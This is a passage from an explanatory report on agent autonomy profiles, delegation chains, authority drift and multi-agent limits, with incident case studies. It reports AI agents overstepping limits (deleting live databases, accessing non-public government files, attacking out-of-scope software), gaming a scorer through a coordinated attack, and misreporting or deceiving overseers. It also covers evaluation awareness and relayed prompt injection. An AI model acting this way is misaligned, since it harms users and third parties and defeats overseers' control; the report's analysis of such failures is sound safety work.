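| Product authority | None | Signed rule that reserves these decisions | Head of finance | Six months | Ask the head of finance what "sales" should include |
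| Tool permission | Read the sales table, edit one query and run it in an isolated copy; rerun the live report after approval | Test calls, including some that should fail | Database administrator | End of each task | After a refusal, ask and don't try another account |
| Reach | 400 inboxes, through a rerun | Trace in an isolated copy | Duty engineer | Any change to the program or mailing list | Block the rerun if there are more recipients |
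| Side-effect scope | An edited query, a temporary copy, $20 and one message; the 400 emails once a person has looked at the totals and approved | File comparison, spending log and mail log | Head of finance | Noon | Stop and ask before any other effect |

For competence and reach, the owner has to keep the finding up to date but doesn't set the value. The evidence has to support the limit. If 294 out of 300 repairs are correct, the true success rate is probably between about 96% and 99%, which is high enough for the 95% limit. If only 290 were correct, the range would start at about 94%, so the company would need more trials or a lower limit. For a rule, the evidence is the grant itself, along with logs that show whether the agent follows it.

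The expiry dates also differ, because a test result becomes unreliable as soon as the system changes, while a rule can last until someone withdraws it. Giving a rule an expiry date forces its owner to reconsider it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats persistence as a separate dimension, defined by whether an agent's goals, memory, credentials and obligations survive from one task to the next. The sales agent's right to start repairs lasts for three months, but its right to rerun the live report ends with each task.

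Suppose the company now wants the agent to send the report without anyone looking at the totals. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* offers a principle for such cases called "justified delegation", under which an agent's range of action should widen only where there is evidence for five things: a record of where results come from, clear limits on authority, ways to detect failure, safe recovery, and suitable human control. The paper presents the principle as a heuristic and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

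The sales agent could probably meet most of these conditions, but safe recovery is a problem because nobody can recall the emails once they are sent. The company could hold each email in a queue for an hour so that someone can cancel it, a version of what Safin and Balta call write staging. This helps only if someone is awake to check the queue. If the agent runs at 3 a.m., a longer delay or an independent check of the totals would help more than another 300 repair trials.

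### Changing one entry at a time

If the properties are separate, the company should be able to change one without changing the rest, but in practice a change to one entry can automatically affect another or make it out of date.

| Change | What changes automatically | What the company should review |
|---|---|---|
| A new model makes 299 correct repairs in 300 trials | Perhaps how readily the agent starts work or asks | Whether to give it more decision authority |
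| The agent must wait for a request | Nothing else | Whether repairs will still finish by noon |
| The agent loses the right to approve its own repairs | Nothing else | Whether the harness still accepts its approvals |
| The agent may estimate missing days | Nothing else | Competence, because the trials covered only renamed columns |
| The agent may decide what "sales" includes | Nothing else | Competence, and whether customers should receive the new figure |
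| The database account gains write access to the sales table | Reach | Whether a written rule is enough to protect the table |
| The company now accepts up to $50 in costs | Nothing else | Whether the software still stops the agent at $20 |

The authority rows show the clearest separation, since a change in authority doesn't automatically change any other entry. The software may keep accepting the agent's approvals after the company has withdrawn its right to give them, so each change needs a review. Reach is the least independent entry, but the company still records it separately because a longer mailing list can change it without changing the rest of the profile.

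Safin and Balta argue that autonomy and agency are coupled in practice. When people are less involved, they have fewer chances to correct errors, so an agent can work reliably only if it has less power to cause harm. They think high autonomy is workable for an agent that continuously reads new laws and posts summaries, because it can't change official records. An agent that files contracts on its own is much harder to justify.

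This coupling is a reason to avoid some combinations, but the properties are still separate. The company could let an unsupervised agent make irreversible changes, though that would be unwise. Safin and Balta draw curves of equally workable combinations, but they describe these as a sketch and assume no formal relationship. Their worked examples show how a designer might use the scheme but don't test whether it improves results.

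### When a level is enough

A single autonomy level is much easier to communicate than a profile. A new user who reads "You approve important actions" knows roughly what to expect. The sales agent's profile has 40 entries for one kind of task. A company with 50 such agents would have 2,000 entries to maintain, and an outdated profile may be worse than none if people trust it. *Toward a Science of Intent* acknowledges that too much specification can make a system unusable or shift work to reviewers.

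Levels also help developers combine agents from different companies. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which an independent body would issue after testing an agent. A certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment, and it would have to be renewed if the tools or environment changed. A developer could then predict that a system made entirely of level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while one made entirely of level 5 agents might be hard to steer.

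Regulators have similar reasons to like levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, the same rules could burden harmless agents and be too weak for dangerous ones. They point to driving automation, where regulators already use a scale. But cars on that scale all do the same kind of work, so regulators know much about the possible harm. A level 4 agent might sort holiday photos or pay suppliers, so regulators can't judge the possible harm from its level alone.

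Two agents can also be assigned different levels when their risks are nearly the same. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. A safety rule that applied only to the level 5 agent would be easy to get around, especially if the person giving approval approves everything.

A level is enough for choosing a mode in an app, comparing products or deciding which agents need closer examination. A profile is worth the work when an agent can affect other people, spend significant money or make changes that are hard to undo. The detail can vary with the risk, as Arora and colleagues recommend, so an agent that only drafts text might need just a few lines. A regulator could use a level and a measure of reach to decide which agents need a profile. Anyone with the profile can work out the level,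 but a duty engineer who has only the level can't tell who decides about refunds.

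## Workflows and multi-agent systems

The sales agent's profile describes one agent that does the whole repair. The company could instead set the steps in advance in code, or divide the work among several agents. It would still have to settle every property in the profile, but those properties would be spread across different people and programs.

### Where the properties sit in a workflow

Suppose the company replaces the agent with a workflow. When `nightly_report` fails, the job scheduler starts a program that calls a model five times, always in the same order.

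| Step | Competence test | Tool permission |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the failure | Compare with an engineer's diagnosis of past failures | Read the error log |
| Find the column's new name | Compare with known changes of name | Read the list of columns |
| Rewrite the query | Compare the totals with a hand-checked copy | Edit a draft of one query |
| Compare the new totals with past reports | Plant wrong totals and count how many it finds | Read the test results and past reports |
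| Write a summary for the engineer | Check that it mentions missing days and changes of meaning | Send one message to one address |

The initiative lies with the trigger, because the model can't start the workflow, add a step or skip one. Each step can have narrower permissions than a single agent would. For example, the step that reads the error log can't edit anything, since the log might contain text written by an outsider.

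The developer has made many decisions in advance, such as leaving missing days blank, and needs either authority over methodology or approval from someone who has it. The model still makes choices within each step. For example, it could subtract refunds when it rewrites the query.

A workflow is often the better choice for tasks with predictable steps. Arora and colleagues want teams, before building an agent, to justify it in writing and state how much it must improve on the current process. In their hospital example, the system must reduce discharge delays and errors in medication lists by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. They would reject an agent if a fixed workflow already performs adequately, and they would reject a group of agents if its only advantage is conceptual neatness.

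### How errors compound

If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

To succeed 95% of the time overall, the workflow would need steps that each succeed about 99% of the time.

Failures are seldom fully independent. The workflow succeeds 95% of the time if all five steps fail on the same nights, perhaps because the error log is garbled, and 75% of the time if no two steps ever fail on the same night. The 77% figure is therefore near the bottom of the range, provided that each step succeeds 95% of the time. Steps may succeed less often in the workflow than in testing, because developers often test a step on tidier inputs than the previous step produces. If that lowers each rate to 90%, the overall rate with independent failures is only 59%.

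Checks can greatly reduce undetected errors and, when combined with retries, raise the success rate. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of failures, never rejects good work, and stops the workflow when it finds a problem. The workflow still finishes correctly on 77% of nights, but it stops and waits for a person on about 18% and finishes with an undetected error on about 4%, down from 23% without checks. If the workflow instead retries a step once when the check catches a failure, and the retry succeeds 95% of the time, the overall success rate rises to 94%.

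That gain depends on the second attempt not repeating the first mistake. If the second attempt succeeds only 20% of the time because the model misreads "gross_amount" the same way again, the overall rate is 81%. A check by the same model may miss the error for the same reason. Shared weaknesses make the steps fail on the same runs, which raises the chain's success rate, but they also make the checks less likely to catch errors. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a whole network can have a similar problem if it relies on too few kinds of agent, because one failure can turn into many.

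They also propose splitting any task whose result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, until each piece has a result that someone or something can check. Splitting helps because it creates more places where a reliable check can catch an error. It doesn't improve the odds by itself, since ten independent steps that each succeed 97.5% of the time give about a 78% chance of overall success, almost the same as the original five steps.

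### What an orchestrator passes on

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator might give the query to one sub-agent and the message for customers to another. It passes on a description of the task, some data, tools or credentials, and perhaps a budget, a deadline or the right to make certain decisions. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, in which a delegate follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may divide up the objective and pursue its own sub-goals. An agent's task can even be to find other agents and assign them work.

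Competence doesn't pass from one agent to another. An orchestrator that repairs queries well may choose a sub-agent that doesn't, so the company has to test both. It also has to test how well the orchestrator chooses sub-agents and describes their tasks.

The reasons for a task often get lost when one agent delegates it to another. As Surapani and colleagues describe it, the orchestrator summarises the user's request and gives the sub-agent part of the summary. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the connected system can't recover the missing reasons.

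A sub-agent may also follow a bad instruction without objecting. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that people carry out without question. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to chains of agents, where a small misreading can spread far down the chain if every agent passes it on. They want agents to question a request that breaks no safety rule but is ambiguous in context.

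Supervision becomes indirect too. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no access to C's work. B can send A a signed report on that work, but the signature only shows that B wrote the report, so A still depends on B's ability to judge the work correctly.

### Attenuation

Attenuation means that each delegate gets no more than its delegator may pass on:

Rights(delegate) ⊆ Passable(delegator) ⊆ Rights(delegator)

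An agent isn't always allowed to pass on the rights it holds. Suppose the orchestrator may read the sales table, edit the query and, after approval, rerun the live report, but the company lets it pass on only the first two rights. A sub-agent that has to find the new column name then gets permission to read the table and nothing else. Tomašev and colleagues call rules about what an agent may pass on "meta-permissions". An agent can be good enough at a task to have a permission but too poor a judge of other agents to pass it on.

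According to Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a company that tries to avoid the problem by forbidding agents to pass on any rights also fails, because delegates who can't issue a narrower permission tend to share their full credentials.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add delegation to access rules that an organisation already has. In their model, software allows agent a to use right r on object o only if there is a person u for whom three conditions hold:

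Allowed(a, r, o) ⇒ ∃u: Holds(u, r, o) ∧ Chain(u, a) ∧ InScope(a, o)

An agent may use a person's right to act on an object only if the person holds that right, an unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from the person to the agent, and the agent is active in a part of the organisation that covers the object. For example, Alice is allowed to read a project's documents and change its code. She delegates to an agent called Planner until the end of the day. Planner lets DocReader view documents and Copilot change the code. When DocReader opens a document, the software traces DocReader's right back through Planner to Alice. The delegation model can also limit how many times agents may pass a right on.

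Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, every right an agent uses traces back to a person who holds it. They don't prove that each agent has fewer rights than the one before it. That would require a way to tell which of two sets of rights is narrower, which they leave to the people who write the rules for each field. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the median check took less than 7 milliseconds in their largest simulated test, which had over 780,000 recorded relations.

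### Revocation and authority drift

DocReader and Copilot should also lose their access if Alice withdraws her delegation to Planner. In Ibrahim and Li's model, they lose it at the next check unless another valid chain of delegation remains. If a colleague with the same rights has also delegated to Planner, cancelling Alice's delegation may change nothing in practice. The company therefore has to look for every chain that leads to an agent before it can say the agent has lost a right.

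An action may also go through just after someone has withdrawn permission for it, if the request and the revocation cross in transit. A credential can outlast its task, which Bucci calls "ghost execution", as the flight-booking token could. Even quick revocation can't recall data that a sub-agent has already copied elsewhere.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authority drift" for cases in which the permission at the end of a chain is broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the authority granted at the start. Suppose the engineer asks the orchestrator to repair the query by noon, and the orchestrator tells a sub-agent to "get the report working". At two o'clock, the sub-agent reruns the live report from a shared account. Its permission has become broader, because the engineer asked only for a repair to the query. It is also harder to trace, because the log shows only the shared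 account, and it has outlasted the engineer's deadline.

Attenuated credentials would have blocked the rerun, but a request can also drift through rewording alone. If the orchestrator had asked for "correct sales figures", the sub-agent could have subtracted refunds using only its permission to edit the query. Each change can be small, so comparing each instruction with the previous one may not reveal the drift. A reviewer has to compare the final action with the original request, which is one reason to attach the request's scope and origin to every tool call.

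### Why limits on each agent don't limit the group

Suppose one agent may read customer data but has no outside connection, and another may publish to the company's website but can't read customer data. Neither can disclose the data alone, but they can do it together if the first can send the second a message or leave a file where the second will find it.

Reach(A and B together) ⊇ Reach(A) ∪ Reach(B)

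The left side can be larger because one agent's output becomes another's input. In the example with Alice, attenuation stops DocReader from changing the code when a document contains a hidden instruction to do so. But DocReader could repeat the instruction in its report, and Planner could pass it to Copilot, which is allowed to change code. Every access check would succeed. Ibrahim and Li allow for this by claiming protection only where nobody has separately delegated access to the code.

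Spending limits have the same weakness. Ten sub-agents with a limit of $20 each can spend $200, so a $20 limit on the whole task has to be shared among them. A group of ten also contains 45 pairs, and a harmful combination may involve more than two agents, so nobody can review every combination by hand.

Arora and colleagues would forbid particular combinations of tools and require a person or a fixed program to verify the work before any later step that changes something. The company could check every website page for customer data just before publication, whichever agent wrote it. It could also remove the connection between the two agents, but it would have to find all the indirect connections too.

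### Agreement among agents

Suppose three reviewing agents agree that the sales report can go out before a person has looked at the totals. If each agent is right about the totals 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right about 90% of the time. Their agreement is evidence about the totals, but much weaker if all three run the same model.

None of the three agents may waive the company's rule, even if they all agree. Their agreement is also no evidence that the company has dropped the rule. If one of them reports that "the team approved the rerun", the next agent to read the message may mistake their shared opinion for permission.

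A vote can carry authority if someone with authority has made a rule granting it. Ibrahim and Li describe a form of delegation that is valid only when a set number of principals approve it, such as two of three department heads. The approval counts because of the rule and the voters' positions. A company could also give this approval role to three agents.

### The hospital discharge system

Arora and colleagues describe a hospital system in which an orchestrator and three sub-agents prepare patients to go home. The table applies the profile to each role. Plain text gives what Arora and colleagues specify, and *italics* mark additions that complete the profile.

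| Property | Orchestrator | Medication agent | Payer and scheduling agent | Discharge agent | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | *Finds planted conflicts between results* | *Finds discrepancies that a pharmacist has marked in old charts* | *Finds the right insurance approval and suitable appointments* | *Writes drafts that match the agreed medication list* | *Catches planted errors in drafts* |
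| Initiative | *Starts when a clinician opens a discharge* | *Starts only when assigned* | *Starts only when assigned* | *Starts only when assigned* | Can override the system and stop it |
| Decision authority | May not settle conflicts between sub-agents | May not change standing medication orders | *May not accept an appointment* | May not sign the discharge order | Settles conflicts and signs off the discharge |
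| Methodology authority | Divides up the task | *May not choose which record prevails* | *Chooses how to search* | *Chooses the layout* | *Decides which record prevails* |
| Product authority | *None* | *None* | *None* | *None* | *Decides what "ready to go home" means for this patient* |
| Tool permission | *Read the sub-agents' results* | Read health and pharmacy records | Use insurance and booking systems, *without confirming bookings* | *Write to a drafts folder* | *Sign orders and send instructions* |
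| Reach | *Whatever the sub-agents can cause* | *The patient, through a missed discrepancy* | *The insurer's decision and the patient's appointments* | *The patient, if a clinician signs without reading* | *The patient directly* |
| Side-effect scope | Messages to clinicians; patient data kept only until the episode closes, unless authorised | Reports of discrepancies to the orchestrator | *Requests to the insurer with no more data than needed* | Drafts, with nothing sent to the patient | *Treatment that the clinician may order* |

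Arora and colleagues sort actions into autonomous, advisory and prohibited tiers, so their specification is most detailed on decision authority and tool permission. None of the agents may sign orders, change standing medication or send instructions to patients. The specification doesn't include a competence test for any single agent or define what starts the system.

Suppose the medication agent confirms that a patient needs a certain drug, and the payer agent finds that the insurer won't cover it. The orchestrator could suggest a cheaper substitute that would satisfy both requirements, but the policy requires it to take the conflict to a clinician, because weighing a drug against its price is a medical decision. The policy also requires the orchestrator to escalate after "N attempts", so the hospital needs to define what an attempt may include. Asking the medication agent to recheck the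 record seems harmless, but asking it to look for a substitute begins to resolve the conflict without the clinician.

Filling in the table exposes other gaps. The payer agent works with booking systems, and the policy lets the system retrieve schedules but has no rule on whether an agent may book an appointment. Both the orchestrator and the discharge agent draft discharge instructions, so the clinician needs to know which draft to sign. Arora and colleagues present the example as an illustration, and a real hospital would presumably find such gaps when it filled in the details.

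The agents' combined reach needs its own entry. The medication agent can read the whole chart, and the payer agent can send information to the insurer. The policy closes the direct route between them by forbidding sub-agents to exchange messages outside their scope. However, the orchestrator receives messages from both and could relay chart information, so the hospital also needs to check what reaches the insurer.

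### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of these later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

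Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked, because many of them had tasks that were impossible as set and wanted a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. Their recorded reasoning shows that agents recognised the attack as outside their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

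The agents also built something like an organisation. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, which had a much smaller budget, and began assigning work, though no principal had put it in charge. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

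The agents invented rules for one another, using words such as HOLD, VETO and GO. The rules sometimes worked sensibly, as when an agent waited for objections before replacing another's missing file. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages. A signature could show which agent had sent an instruction, but no agent had the right to authorise an attack.

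Even one of the AI agents METR used to analyse the transcripts confused agreement with authority. It was reviewing a case in which an attacking agent had submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. The reviewer suggested that an earlier analysis might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacking agent had approval from the board. METR itself calls the behaviour malicious and deceptive.

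A rule against starting unrequested work may not prevent this if it applies only to each agent separately, because an agent that receives an assignment from another agent has, in a sense, been asked to do it. After the first few agents had started the project, hundreds could join on request, though no principal had set the group's goal. METR notes that the agents may have taken such assignments as instructions, and one researcher told METR that training to collaborate could explain the behaviour. An assignment from another agent should therefore count as a request only if it traces back to a principal.

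The number of agents is another reason for a group limit. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such a project, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would. An agent could look safe in a thousand separate tests and still be part of an unsafe group, especially if other agents readily follow one that starts a project.

The agents broke limits that already applied to each of them, and proper isolation would have prevented the collaboration without a group limit. But isolation failed, and a group limit would have given OpenAI a separate reason to stop the agents once many of them began working towards the same unassigned goal. Nobody tested such a limit, so the incident doesn't show that one would have worked.

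It is also poor evidence of how often ordinary agents would behave this way. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. METR had six days on site and so much material to review that it had to rely heavily on AI analysis that it considers unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

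If the sales company used several agents, it could add an entry for group initiative to its profile. The entry might forbid any shared goal that doesn't trace back to a principal, and require every agent involved to be paused when two or more start work on such a goal. The duty engineer would be responsible for the limit, because no single agent's log would show a breach. The engineer would also have to watch what the agents change, because the agents in July used several channels, and a monitor on only one channel would have missed some of the messages.

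## Incidents in which one property was mistaken for another

The agents that attacked Hugging Face treated assignments from one another as if they came from a principal. Incidents with a single agent often involve similar mistakes, and sometimes the user or the developer makes them. Mint reported that by May 2026 METR's database contained 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent. The database can't show how often agents go wrong, since it leaves out the tasks that went well, but the details of a case can show which limit was missing.

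### Replit: an instruction taken for a technical limit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code. The University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the task as a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to alter code without permission. The agent was also supposed to show him every proposed change before making it, according to SFist (2025).

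None of these instructions affected the agent's access to the live database. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives on the ninth day.

The freeze was a rule about side effects, and Lemkin relied on it as if the software enforced it, though he had reason to doubt that it did. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* quotes a post in which he wrote that he had been excited the day before to get back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes".

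After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He tried anyway and recovered his data, according to Vanlightly. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. The guide was a much better source than the agent on what the platform could do.

The popular account of a cover-up is less certain. Huang and SFist both report that the agent invented data to hide the loss. But Tom's Hardware seems to place Lemkin's complaints about made-up data before the deletion, so at least some of the made-up data probably had another cause. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence because a model can produce a familiar human excuse whatever caused the action.

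The smallest useful change would have been a freeze button that made the agent's database account read-only. Replit's fix went further by separating the development database from the live one, so an agent that ignores a freeze should damage only the development copy.

### PocketOS: permission taken for authority

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account of what happened.

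The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the account. One call deleted the live database in nine seconds, and the backups appeared to be deleted too. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

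Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions ruled out destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. It acted as if having a working token meant it was allowed to use it. It also misjudged what the deletion would affect, and in the explanation it wrote for Crane, it said it had guessed that only staging would be affected. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. However, Railway confirms the main facts, that the agent found the token and used it to delete the volume.

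Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because none of the narrower tokens Railway lists is limited to changing domains. If Crane needed to manage the live site's domains, even a token for that one environment might have allowed the agent to delete the live database.

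Delaying deletion would have been a more reliable fix. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while deletions through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately. This difference was publicly known. When another customer lost a volume this way on 13 April, an employee replied in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* that the documentation described such deletions as permanent.

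After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to its API. It also recovered all of PocketOS's data and says the backups had only looked unavailable. The delay gives people two days to notice and undo the result when an agent exceeds its authority, but it doesn't stop the agent from doing so.

### AWS: approval of a tool taken for approval of an outcome

In December 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to one of its systems. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) explains that Kiro normally needs two people to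 approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

Amazon disputes this account of the cause. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer asked about it. A spokesperson said Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", although The Decoder cites a narrower denial, that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

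The access settings explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Gizmodo similarly notes that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent made this one. Amazon is right that a role with too many permissions is dangerous whoever uses it. A single incident can't show whether AI made the outage more likely, because that would require comparing how often agents and engineers with such access delete live systems.

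According to the Financial Times, the engineers had approved Kiro's work on the system, which is not the same as approving an outage. Huang distinguishes between authorising a task, its individual operations and its outcome, and argues that someone can approve 47 operations in a row without learning where they lead. That is a real problem for long sequences, but it fits this case poorly because deleting a live environment is a single, recognisable operation. An engineer who saw "Delete the live Cost Explorer environment?" would probably have refused.

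Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is close to the smallest change that would have helped, provided the reviewer sees the specific action. A reviewer who approves only the engineer's access could repeat the original confusion.

Amazon gave a similar explanation for a later outage on its shopping site. It acknowledged that AI tools had played some part but blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to have too broad an impact. In both explanations, the company in effect describes a failure to limit how far an action's effects could spread.

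### Muse: a standing permission taken for consent to each deal

In September 2026 the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling a keyboard using Muse, Meta's agent. Muse accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had assumed that Muse would ask him about offers, but later realised that he had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt. The price also appeared incorrectly. Mint reports that Meta said Muse hadn't breached its privacy controls and promised to make the prompt clearer.

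Muse seems to have stayed within its tool permissions. Whether it had authority depends on what Robb agreed to. If the prompt had read "Accept any offer and send buyers your address without asking again", choosing "Always" would have given Muse that authority, even if he regretted it later. If he chose "Always" out of habit, the setting is poor evidence of what he wanted.

The two effects also call for different treatment, because Robb might have been able to withdraw from the commitment to sell but couldn't undo the disclosure of the address. The smallest change would have been a better-worded prompt, which could have asked for the lowest acceptable price and asked about the address separately.

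### Medicare: a research goal taken for a right of access

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that one of its internal models had opened non-public parts of an Australian government service. The model had been researching public statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it acted in ways OpenAI hadn't permitted, according to Mint. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed the model had accessed public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

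The model had a legitimate goal and could reach the files, but neither gave it a right to open them. OpenAI couldn't have given it that right either. A company can authorise its agent to look for a figure, but only the Australian government can decide who may read its unpublished files. An agent's principal often has no authority over the systems the agent visits.

OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, restricted internet access and more monitoring. A list of approved websites might not have been enough, because a portal that publishes statistics could reasonably be on it. The smallest change would have been a rule to use only published pages, with clear permission for the model to report that it couldn't find the figure. Monitoring would still be useful in case the model broke the rule.

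### GPT-6 Astra: competence taken for restraint

A more capable model may understand its instructions better and still be no more likely to keep within them. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave the model a security exercise inside a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off, and recorded whether it attacked software outside the exercise. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

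These percentages combine restraint with skill, because a run counts only if the attack succeeds:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose both Sol and Astra had attempted an attack in 60% of runs. If Sol succeeded in 10.5% of its attempts and Astra in 48.7%, they would still have succeeded in 6.3% and 29.2% of all runs. Astra would be much better at attacks but no less restrained. There is separate evidence of a large gap in skill. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). That exercise measured only ability, since breaking in was the assigned goal.

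Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra also did other unsanctioned things more often than the older models, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers. But it was more careful in one respect, often asking for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

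Astra did better than Sol overall in OpenAI's own tests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol exceeded its authorised scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a broader simulation, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. But Astra got more flags for searching for credentials.

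The results don't contradict each other, since the tests put the models in different situations. A model can also learn to avoid one well-known mistake without becoming more careful elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings.

AISI's main reservation about its results is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. But unsanctioned attacks also happen outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack.

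The comparison between Sol and Astra can't establish a trend, because a single difference between two models could come from their skill, their training or how readily each recognises a test. GPT-5.5's result of zero adds a third point in the same direction, but one company made all three models, and AISI compared them in one set of simulations. OpenAI's test would suggest the opposite trend, from 48% down to zero. To find out whether newer models break limits more often, researchers would have to run many models from several developers through the same varied tests and count attempts separately from successes.

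OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI found. If these reports are right, OpenAI held back a capable model because it didn't reliably stay within scope.

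GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has since released, scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its measured restraint hardly changed. It performed about the same on most alignment tests, which cover whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which makes good test results less reassuring.

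In AISI's simulation, the smallest change would have been to the automated reply. If no authorised person has answered a request, a harness can treat it as refused and notify the agent. This wouldn't have stopped every attack, because Astra occasionally carried one out even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. To stop those attacks, OpenAI would need its classifiers or some other control outside the model.

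### Poor judgement or plain error

An agent makes a plain error when it gets a fact wrong, such as which database a command will delete. It shows poor judgement when it knows enough to see that it lacks the authority to take an action, but takes it anyway. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the agent's beliefs had been true.

The PocketOS agent showed poor judgement even apart from its mistake about the volume. If the volume had belonged only to staging, the agent would still have deleted it without being asked, using a token meant for something else. The mistake made the harm much worse. Astra also showed poor judgement in the runs where it recognised the reply as automated. According to Punto Informatico, it sometimes justified its attacks by claiming that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them. The attacks were harmless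 because they took place in a simulation, but the targets were still out of scope.

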